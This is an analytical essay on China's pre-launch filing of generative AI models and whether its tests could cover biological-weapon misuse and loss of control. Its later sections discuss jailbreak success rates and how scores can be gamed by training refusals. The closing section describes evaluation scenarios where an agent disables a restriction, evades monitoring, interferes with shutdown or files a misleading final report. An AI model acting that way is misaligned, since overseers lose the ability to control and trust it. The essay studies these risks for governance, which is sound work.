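# Could China's pre-launch filing of AI models be used to oversee catastrophic risk?

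## How China's pre-launch filing works and why it might be extended

In China, a company that wants to open a chatbot, an image generator or a similar service to the public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The company submits documents about the model and the results of its own tests. Officials then try the model through accounts the company sets up, and the CAC either accepts the filing or tells the company to make changes. This procedure, called large model filing (大模型备案), dates from 2023, and its use has grown fast. The latest count, from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), was 1,245 services by 31 October 2026.

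Officials built the filing mainly to keep politically forbidden and otherwise illegal material out of these services' answers. Whether it could also help guard against catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event with mass casualties or damage on the scale of a major disaster, is a separate question. The two main dangers here are a model helping somebody make a biological weapon and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Both dangers come mostly from frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model that never produces forbidden political content could still be capable of helping someone culture a pathogen, so passing a check on political content is very little evidence about these dangers.

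### Article 17 and who must file

The filing is based on Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires anyone who provides a generative AI service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithms behind the service. Roughly, the phrase covers services through which large numbers of people could form opinions or organise. The legal scholar Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the phrase already appeared in 2018 rules on internet services and sees the 2023 measures as a continuation of the CAC's long work on controlling online content.

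Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The CAC seems to require filing for a wide range of public-facing services. The fullest account of its practice is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. (The title refers to a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.) According to Bit Wise, all the usual chatbots and image generators have to file, including those that users reach through an API, and industry anecdotes suggest that some products meant only for business customers do too.

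Article 17 is one sentence long and does not mention test accounts or officials holding a model back. For filing, it refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. Read literally, Article 17 would let a company open its service first and file the algorithm afterwards, but officials have not applied it that way. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice started first and that formal law-making may follow.

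### Two tracks, and a lighter third

China keeps registers of many things, including construction projects, published books and the colour of cars. Sheehan explains in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* that officials normally use such registers (备案) to keep a record, without approving anything. The algorithm registry began in 2022 as a register of this kind. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the 2022 rules cover a range of algorithms, including those that personalise news feeds, rank search results and dispatch work. Further rules, in force from January 2023, extended the filing duty to services that synthesise text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and to the companies that supply such services with technology.

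This older algorithm registration still exists. According to the Guangzhou government's guide for local businesses, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a company needs four documents for it: a signed undertaking, a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text that the regulator will publish. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise considered the registration largely a formality.

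The large model filing is more demanding than algorithm registration because officials test the model directly, often several times. The CAC set it up in parallel, for generative AI alone. In 2024 the regulator did not use the name, and outsiders could infer that a second system existed mostly because the CAC published the generative AI filings in a different place from the rest. At least one city government now uses the name openly, in the Guangzhou guide. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a settled "dual filing" system and give the example of a product that contains a text generator, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The company puts the search and ranking algorithms through algorithm registration, and the generator through the large model filing.

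Apps that only call a model someone else has already filed now go through a lighter procedure, registration (登记) with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of October 2026, the CAC had counted 955 registrations, in addition to 1,245 full filings.

### A filing from start to finish

Much of what outsiders know about the filing steps comes from Bit Wise's interviews, between April and June 2024, with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points but agreed that the procedure kept changing. Their accounts give a good picture of the process in mid-2024, and newer sources confirm or correct only parts of it.

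The company first tests its own model and writes a security self-assessment report. It attaches the user service agreement, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the test questions. A national standard for these tests lists 31 risks and sets fixed pass marks. According to the newer account by Yin and colleagues, companies disclose somewhat more across the two filings, including how they manage risk, keep records, arrange human oversight, and assess robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity.

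The file goes to the CAC's provincial office. According to the Guangzhou government, that office passes large model filings to the national CAC, which publishes the filing number after acceptance. In 2024 the lawyers disagreed about what the provincial office did with a file. Some had seen provincial officials run their own tests, while others thought the province only forwarded the papers. It was also unclear whether a company applied on its own initiative or waited for the CAC to ask.

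Unlike a register, the procedure then involves testing the model before the public can use it. The company creates test accounts, and officials, or according to some sources outside agencies working for them, put questions to the model. The CAC has not published these questions, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the priority. If the testers dislike the answers, the company retrains or adjusts the model and they test it again, repeating this until it passes. One of the lawyers said a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and come back. Some companies may repeat the process for a long time.

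The wait has probably shortened, at least in Beijing. City officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, 216 models in the city had completed the filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings nationwide in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 that the CAC accepted in September and October, or more than two a day.

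Once the CAC has accepted a service, the provider must display the model's name and filing number to users. The provider also stays in contact with the regulator, which Bit Wise compares to the ongoing conversation between Chinese officials and ordinary online platforms. Under Article 19 of the Chinese central government's measures, officials carrying out an inspection can also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms and supply technical help. Article 21 lets the authorities suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Officials also act after launch. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm digest Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

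It is less clear how often officials review a model again after it has been filed. Article 17 provides for changes to a filing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China reported only one change in September and October 2026, compared with those 133 new filings. Companies update their models far more often. Perhaps the figure covers only changes to the published details, and officials hear of new versions informally. If it covers all changes, most updates reach the public without being filed.

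### One word for safety and security

Article 17 requires an *anquan* assessment (安全评估). *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them, and the choice can be arbitrary. The test standard for the filing is SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which China's market regulator published jointly with the national standards body. The official English title on its cover is "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the same document in May 2026 as SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), with "Basic Safety Requirements" in the subtitle.

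The wording of Article 17 does not limit the assessment to political content, so a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would fit under the existing term, *anquan*. But a Chinese official who calls for more AI *anquan* may have in mind censorship, hacking, the stability of the state, accidents, or several of these, so the word alone is not evidence that anyone in authority is thinking about catastrophe.

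### The argument for extending the filing

Much of the appeal of extending the filing process is that it already exists. Companies know the procedure, officials already ask for test results, and in early 2024 Zhang described China as the only country that required this kind of security assessment before launch. The CAC has also repeatedly expanded the process. Sheehan describes how the algorithm registry began as a modest transparency measure, then gained a separate process for technology suppliers, and later came to include testing of generative models. Officials introduced that testing by asking companies for more, although the text of the 2023 rules did not explicitly change the registration process.

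Regulators have also recently taken up a new kind of risk. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions and other human-like services that treat users' emotional dependence as its own risk category, as a blog post from the University of Cologne points out. The rules came into force in July, and by the autumn the new filings included a human-like service. The extension was quick but fairly modest, since emotional dependence still arises from what a chatbot tells its users, and regulators could approach it with skills they already had.

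To get from there to catastrophic risk, five things have to be true.

1. The state sees models before launch and can hold them back.
2. Its tests can be adapted to catastrophic risks. Officials would have to learn what a model enables a person to do, or what it might do by itself, as well as whether its answers contain forbidden material.
3. The authorities want this. Somebody with power over the filing has to think the risks serious enough to justify delaying a Chinese product.
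4. The filing reaches the models and moments that matter. A test just before public launch is of little use if the danger lies in a model that never gets a public launch, or arises earlier.
5. The testers would be competent and suitably motivated. They need the expertise to find a dangerous capability, and no strong reason to overlook one.

Some failures of these premises would be easier to fix than others. A government can pay for better tests and train better testers. But if the filing doesn't cover the dangerous models, better tests would not help until the rules on who must file also changed.

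### Registration or licence?

In early 2024, two of the best-known scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about whether the state can actually hold back a model's release.

Zhang calls the requirement in Article 17 a licence and reports that eleven companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, received theirs on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the rules took effect. Zhang claims that the requirement then softened, and that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their security assessments with the CAC's local offices. This claim is based on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. It fits Zhang's larger thesis that China's AI rules work above all as a signal to investors and officials that the leadership wants the industry to grow.

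Sheehan gives the opposite history, in which the rules described a registration and regulators turned it into something "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

For frontier models, it matters whether filing is a registration or a licence. If companies only have to register, a catastrophic-risk test would add another document to the file, but officials would have no point at which to stop a dangerous launch. Zhang worries about roughly this outcome, and warns that leniency could leave regulation lagging until accidents or even disasters follow. If acceptance works like a licence, the CAC can already block launches and would use a new test to decide which to allow. Bit Wise draws the same contrast and suggests that a licensing system could become a formidable tool for governing frontier AI risks.

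The later evidence favours Sheehan, at least for services that offer their own model to the public. Bit Wise, whose interviews took place several months after Zhang's, concluded that regulators get access before launch and can block a service they are unhappy with. In the legal trade press, Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* also reports that services that fail the security assessment cannot launch. Yin and colleagues add that in 2026 the CAC may take down public services that have skipped the filing, and that app stores must check compliance before they list a service.

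Zhang's lawyers may have been right. They spoke of companies registering with local offices, which closely resembles the lighter procedure that the CAC now reports for apps built on someone else's filed model. If the lawyers had noticed that procedure, the two scholars were describing different groups of companies. No source confirms this, but it would explain why well-informed people gave such different answers within a few months.

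It is unclear how willing the CAC is to use its power, because it publishes acceptances but not refusals. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Bit Wise warns against inferring a refusal rate from this, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them. Official statements tend to emphasise speed. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing and lower its cost to companies, and Beijing's one-to-one guidance reflects the same approach. If a chatbot gives the wrong answer about history, the company can reasonably adjust the model and try again. But more fine-tuning may not remove a dangerous capability, and officials would then have to refuse the launch or delay it for a long time. Outsiders cannot tell whether they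 have ever done that to a leading company.

The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Before a public launch in mainland China, officials can use the model much as a customer would, read the company's documents, and withhold acceptance. This power comes more from practice than from the text of Article 17, so the CAC could add a catastrophic-risk test without a new law, but it could also drop the test without telling anyone.

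## What the filing tests now measure

Officials can hold a model back before launch, but they can refuse it only for something their tests find. The CAC keeps its testers' questions secret, but companies first test their own models against a public standard that is unusually specific about numbers. Under its scope clause, regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard as a reference, so it is probably a fair guide to what officials look for too.

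### Four texts with nearly the same title

The standard went through four published versions in eighteen months. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in October 2023. It issued the finished document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003 on 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes TC260-003 as the benchmark for the security assessment in Article 17.

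The committee then reworked the document into a full national standard. SAMR, the market regulator, published a draft on 17 May 2024. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, is dated 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. Its drafters include state institutes, universities, and companies that have to pass the test, such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek.

GB/T marks a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. This probably matters little in practice, because the introduction to SAMR's final text ties the standard to filing and registration, and a company that wants to be accepted has a strong reason to submit the results officials expect.

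The February 2024 text was a finished document, though the similar titles make it easy to mistake for a draft. The cover of the Chinese original, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), carries a release date, and a note by the Georgetown translators on TC260's October 2023 draft refers readers to the "final, definitive version" of February. AGORA, a database of AI laws and standards, lists TC260's text as enacted on 29 February 2024.

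### The 31 risks

All four versions use the same number of risks, 31. The final standard sorts them into five groups.

| Group | Risks | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to overthrow the state; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
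| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers too unreliable to help the user |

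The last group concerns services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, automatic control and critical infrastructure. The other 29 risks make up most of what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy" information, which companies must also filter out of their training data.

The Georgetown translators summarized SAMR's 2024 draft as mainly aiming to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standard's testing rules lend that description some support. Companies have to write more test questions for the 17 risks in the first two groups, and the required keyword lists and refusal tests only have to cover those 17. Judged by the number of risks alone, the description would look a little harsh, since only eight are in the political group and several of those, such as terrorism, would worry any government.

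### How a company tests its model

A company starts by writing the test questions itself. SAMR's final standard requires at least 2,000, covering every language and medium the service supports, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These per-risk minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the topics of the remaining 870 or more. It must update the question bank at least once a month.

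Next it has people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. It also uses software to check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions, with keyword lists and classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories). In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A separate test covers refusals, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks. The other holds questions it should answer, including questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

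The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the company updates it weekly. Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company samples the source and must not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. A later check covers the training data as a whole. People examine at least 4,000 items for each medium, and 96 per cent of them must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of that must be clean.

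These pass marks all apply to a whole sample rather than to individual risks. Suppose a company's bank has 2,000 questions and 20 of them concern harm to people's health. A random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten of the 20. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. In the refusal test, if 20 questions in a bank of 500 concern terrorism, a draw of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and the model is allowed to answer up to 15 questions that it should have refused. It could therefore answer every question on terrorism and still pass, as long as it refused nearly everything else. Officials trying the model themselves would probably notice. Still, an average over many answers is a much better measure for offensive content than for dangerous knowledge, where a single answer could be enough to help someone cause serious harm.

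How strictly the numbers bind companies is also debatable. TC260's 2024 document recommended sizes for the question banks and keyword lists, but these did not affect the overall result, and a company could report that it met the requirements only in part if it gave an explanation. SAMR's final standard has the 90 per cent mark and the 5 per cent limit on training sources in its main text, and the other figures in an appendix labelled "for reference". That appendix also contains the list of 31 risks, which was a binding part of the 2024 document.

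Much of the remaining assessment is paperwork. The evaluator reads the company's internal rules, looks for logs and records, and interviews the person responsible for intellectual property and the staff who monitor the service.

TC260's October 2023 draft would have required a company to reassess its model and file it again after every important update. TC260 had dropped the refiling requirement by February 2024, which may help explain why the CAC reports so few changed filings. The national standard likewise requires only that the company repeat its own assessment and keep the record, so a company does not have to refile even a substantially new model under the standard.

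### Pathogens, cyberattacks and self-copying

The list of 31 risks does not mention biology, weapons, hacking or anything a model might do by itself, though some requests for dangerous help would fall under one of its headings.

If somebody says they want to infect a city and asks how, a tester could count a helpful answer under several headings: terrorism, threats to national security, content that the law prohibits, or harm to other people's health. None fits exactly. The terrorism heading, for example, covers promoting terrorism rather than giving technical instructions. But the standard also has a general rule that models must refuse "obviously extreme" questions, so complying with such a blunt request should count as a failure.

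However, the standard does not require the company to ask such a question, and its 50 questions on terrorism could all concern propaganda. The company also chooses the heading. If it treats help with a pathogen as terrorism, the keyword library and the refusal test have to cover the subject, but if it treats that help as harm to health, the only requirement left is a minimum of 20 questions under that heading in the main bank.

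A more careful person would not mention an attack, and might instead ask why a culture keeps dying or how to keep particles of a certain size in the air. No heading covers such a question, and under the same general rule a model should answer anything that is neither obviously extreme nor an obvious attempt to obtain illegal material. The company also has to make its answers more correct and more useful to meet the requirements on accuracy and reliability. This helps nearly everyone who asks about cell cultures, but when the rare person asking wants to make a weapon, a wrong answer would be safer, and the test cannot account for that.

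On cyberattacks, the standard mostly requires companies to protect their own models against injection attacks, data theft and other malicious input. If a model helped somebody carry out an attack, a tester would have to rely on national security, the clause on content prohibited by law, or perhaps privacy and trade secrets. A request for ransomware would probably violate one of these, but a request to find weaknesses in a piece of software probably would not, because security staff make such requests every day for good reasons.

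At least one government-affiliated research institute already measures this danger more directly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. (This is James Zhang of Tsinghua University, not the legal scholar.) The academy evaluated fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and found two to be high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. The filing standard has no comparable measurement.

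Self-copying fits the filing test worst of the three. The test consists of questions and answers, whereas a model that copied itself to another computer would do so by using tools over many steps, possibly without any user asking for it. A tester could ask the model whether it would copy itself and get an acceptable reply. An answer containing a script for self-copying might violate some law and so fall under the catch-all heading, but the tester would still be judging only a piece of text. The company does not have to investigate whether the model can copy itself or whether it would.

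The closest thing to a relevant check is outside the 31 risks. SAMR's final standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The 2024 draft mentioned backdoor attacks only as one kind of malicious input to monitor. The new requirement is presumably aimed at sabotage, but it makes companies look for behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal. But the outside evaluator only checks that the company has a method and has kept records of using it.

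Zhang and colleagues accept that current Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, but argue that the numerical thresholds in the standard show that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. This seems to overstate what the thresholds show. Regulators are willing to set numbers and hold companies to them, which would be useful in any extension of the filing. But the thresholds apply to counts of unacceptable answers and mistaken refusals, so a highly capable model and a very weak one can get the same score. A company can also raise its score by teaching the model to refuse, without removing any of its capabilities.

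### The clause on long-term risks

For a time, the test document mentioned catastrophic risks. In a sentence at the end of the fourth chapter of its February 2024 text, TC260 directed companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. Companies were to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

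Foreign researchers noticed the part on deception and self-replication. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes it as evidence that Chinese scholars and policymakers acknowledge long-term dangers from advanced AI. The sentence is good evidence that somebody on the committee, or close to it, took these dangers seriously, but much weaker evidence about what companies had to do.

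In the Chinese text of TC260's document, the sentence uses 应 ("shall"), the usual word for a requirement in Chinese standards. But the assessment that companies submitted with their filing covered chapters five to eight, and the sentence was in chapter four. Companies did not have to report on it, so they could have ignored it and still reported that they met every requirement. No test question, sample or pass mark related to it. The surrounding paragraph concerned work that companies should do on their own, beyond the document's basic requirements.

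The sentence mentioning biological weapons was not in the October 2023 draft and was added during the following four and a half months. SAMR's draft national standard of May 2024 dropped it, eleven weeks after it first appeared, and the final version does not restore it. The new draft replaced the whole chapter with an overview of problems that generative AI services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. TC260-003 presumably remained the reference for filings until the national standard took effect in November 2025. If so, companies worked for about twenty months under a document that mentioned biological weapons but did not require tests for them.

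There is little evidence that the drafters deleted the sentence on long-term risks because they thought catastrophic risk did not matter. At the same time, they removed the rule that a service built on another company's model must use one that has been filed, the requirement for three responsible people to sign the assessment, and the exact number of offences after which a company should suspend a user. They may have cut the sentence only because they cut the chapter that contained it. It was also hard to apply as part of a national standard, since an evaluator can hardly check whether a company has paid close attention to something. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is guidance, still includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

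But the drafters had eleven months between the draft and the final standard. In that time they added the backdoor inspections, a section on models that run on users' own devices, and a much longer appendix on how to check each requirement. They could also have turned the old sentence into something an evaluator can check, but did not. No published explanation shows whether anyone proposed this.

The committee took only a few months to add a sentence on catastrophic risks to the filing's test document, and even less time to remove it. No test had ever depended on that sentence, so removing it did not change the results companies had to submit. Anyone who wants a test for catastrophic risks today has to write it from scratch.

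### A new benchmark built around 31 risks

More recent work suggests that the filing standard's list of risks is still the starting point. On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which belongs to the industry ministry, invited companies and experts to help it build a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considers existing frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems. Yet the planned benchmark would cover 31 specific risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard. The centre helped draft that standard, so this is almost certainly the same list.

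The centre wants to test models harder. Chen reports that the benchmark will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a model large numbers of unusual inputs. It is meant to help control invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Better tests for jailbreaks would also help against catastrophic misuse, since a model's refusal to help with a pathogen offers little protection if a clever prompt can get round it. But a tester who only tries to extract content on the 31 risks will not find out how easily somebody could extract a laboratory protocol.

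The plan has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Because the project is built around these 31 risks, "value alignment" probably refers to the values in the first group. The term could in principle also include whether a model pursues goals of its own, which is close to loss of control. The *Securities Times* report on the project (2026) lists the same six dimensions without defining them.

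This is one benchmark, from a ministry that does not run the filing, and other new work may be less tied to the list. The trade bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports that China's standards administration commissioned a mandatory national standard in late July 2026 on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The bulletin calls it the first of its kind in the world. Its drafters will struggle to rely on a bank of questions alone, because an agent can give acceptable answers throughout a task and still do something harmful.

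## What tests for biological misuse and loss of control would require

A bank of questions tests only a model's answers. For catastrophic risks, testers need to know at least four things about a model, and each requires its own kind of test.

| What the tester wants to know | Example from biology | Example from loss of control | Does the filing test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model says | Does an answer contain instructions for making a pathogen? | Does the model say it would accept being shut down? | Yes, for its list of 31 risks |
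| What it can do | Can it find the mistake in a failed experiment? | Can it copy itself to another computer? | No |
| What it tends to do unprompted | Does it volunteer dangerous details in reply to a harmless question? | Does it interfere with a shutdown that nobody asked it to resist? | No |
| How well its safeguards hold | Can someone get a dangerous answer by disguising the request? | Can a hostile user talk an agent out of its restrictions? | Barely |

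The filing's refusal test provides some evidence about a model's safeguards, but it does not require companies to disguise their questions, as someone who wanted a weapon would. Officials may try harder to get around refusals when they test the model themselves.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An example is the model tested in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, but had no say in the tests or the findings. The testers found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas examined: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers used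 jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. A more capable model with stronger safeguards could well be safer to put online.

### What a pass mark can establish

The filing's pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 failures in 1,000 answers, which is too many if the failures are usable instructions for growing a pathogen.

If officials instead required a perfect score on 1,000 questions, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that a model's true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A model with a failure rate of *p* gives 1,000 clean answers in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million requests of the same kind would produce about 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, officials would need about three million clean answers in a row.

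Far fewer than 1,000 questions would cover any one danger. The standard's minimum for some headings is 20. If 20 questions concerned pathogens, a perfect score on them would leave an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate.

These bounds also assume that the test questions resemble the requests the model will receive after launch. That is roughly true for ordinary users, but people seeking a weapon word their requests to avoid a refusal, and can try again if the model refuses. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

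The 10 per cent figure is not far from what testers find in current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons succeeds. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it was 6.2 per cent. By the same calculation, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 47 per cent of the time.

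Real attempts are not independent. If a model firmly refuses a request, repeating it in the same words may achieve little, which would make the true figure lower. But attackers also learn from each refusal and share jailbreaks that work. For a determined attacker, this learning probably matters more, so the calculation probably overstates how well the safeguards would hold.

The percentage of acceptable answers is therefore an awkward measure of safeguards, however high officials set the required share. A more useful test would measure how many hours a skilled person needs to get a dangerous answer, and whether the same method then works for everyone else.

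### Biology: benchmarks and expert testers

The easiest way to test what a model can do in biology is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or short tasks that testers can score and repeat on every new model. Some benchmarks test knowledge, and others test whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that models already outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, on writing protocols and on laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several benchmarks into a single score, so that readers can follow the trend from one model to the next. A regulator could run something similar on every frontier model without slowing the filing much.

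Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, it may score well from memory, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private and Concordia AI checks for contamination. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score, and the tester may mistake its refusal for ignorance. This would be a serious problem in China, because the filing gives companies a strong reason to train their models to refuse. To measure capability, officials would need a version of the model with its safeguards turned off or removed, but the test accounts that companies now provide are for the product as customers will see it.

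Benchmarks also cover only what their designers thought of. In expert red-teaming, biologists spend hours or days with a model, ask follow-up questions, disguise their purpose, and judge whether the answers would help an attacker. They can notice dangerous abilities that the benchmark designers missed, and they can tell a plausible protocol from one that would fail. However, the results depend on who the experts are and are hard to compare between models.

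Experts can turn some of their knowledge into a repeatable test. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes 542 prompts that specialists with doctorates wrote and sorted into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should restrict; risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss; and ordinary or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. Testers score how often a model refuses the hazardous prompts and how often it answers the harmless ones. The filing's refusal test has much the same design, so this would be the easiest test in this section for the CAC to adopt. However, it would only measure safeguards against fairly direct requests, and would reveal little about what the model could do without those safeguards.

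SecureBio also found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the models it tracked barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. A pre-launch test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody announces a new model.

### Biology: the laboratory trial

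High benchmark scores matter for catastrophic risk only if the model also helps people do actual laboratory work. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model. The largest public one in this area is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers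 used a harmless stand-in. They told participants only what they had to achieve, so participants had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. The most promising single task was growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without, which just missed significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any individual model.

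There were some signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the group with models. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial advantage. The data make a very large advantage unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

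The result is reassuring about those models but much less informative about current ones. It also covers only people using a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools across a whole project, from planning experiments to automating the laboratory. Someone working with such an agent might need far less of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

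The time the trial took may matter as much to a regulator as its result. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or close to 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended throughout. Eight weeks is about as long as Beijing's average filing now takes from start to finish, and the paper appeared six months after the sessions ended. Even so, the trial was too small to settle the main question. By the usual formula, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in completion from 6 to 12 per cent.

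No regulator could do this for every filing, or even for every frontier model. It would make more sense to run benchmarks on all frontier models, have experts examine those that score highly, and hold a laboratory trial every year or two to check how reliable the benchmarks and expert examinations are.

### Loss of control: watching a model at work

Testers can observe whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but they have no equally direct experiment for loss of control, because nobody can safely wait for the real event. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as arising only when three factors are present together: a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. If this is right, testers can look for each factor separately, in contained simulations, long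 before all three coincide.

In a typical test of this kind, the tester gives an agent an ordinary job, such as tidying up code or managing files, and the tools to do it. The job includes an opportunity to overstep. For example, the agent may find that it could finish faster by switching off a restriction, or that someone is about to shut it down. The tester then examines every step the agent took, because its final report may look acceptable even if it overstepped.

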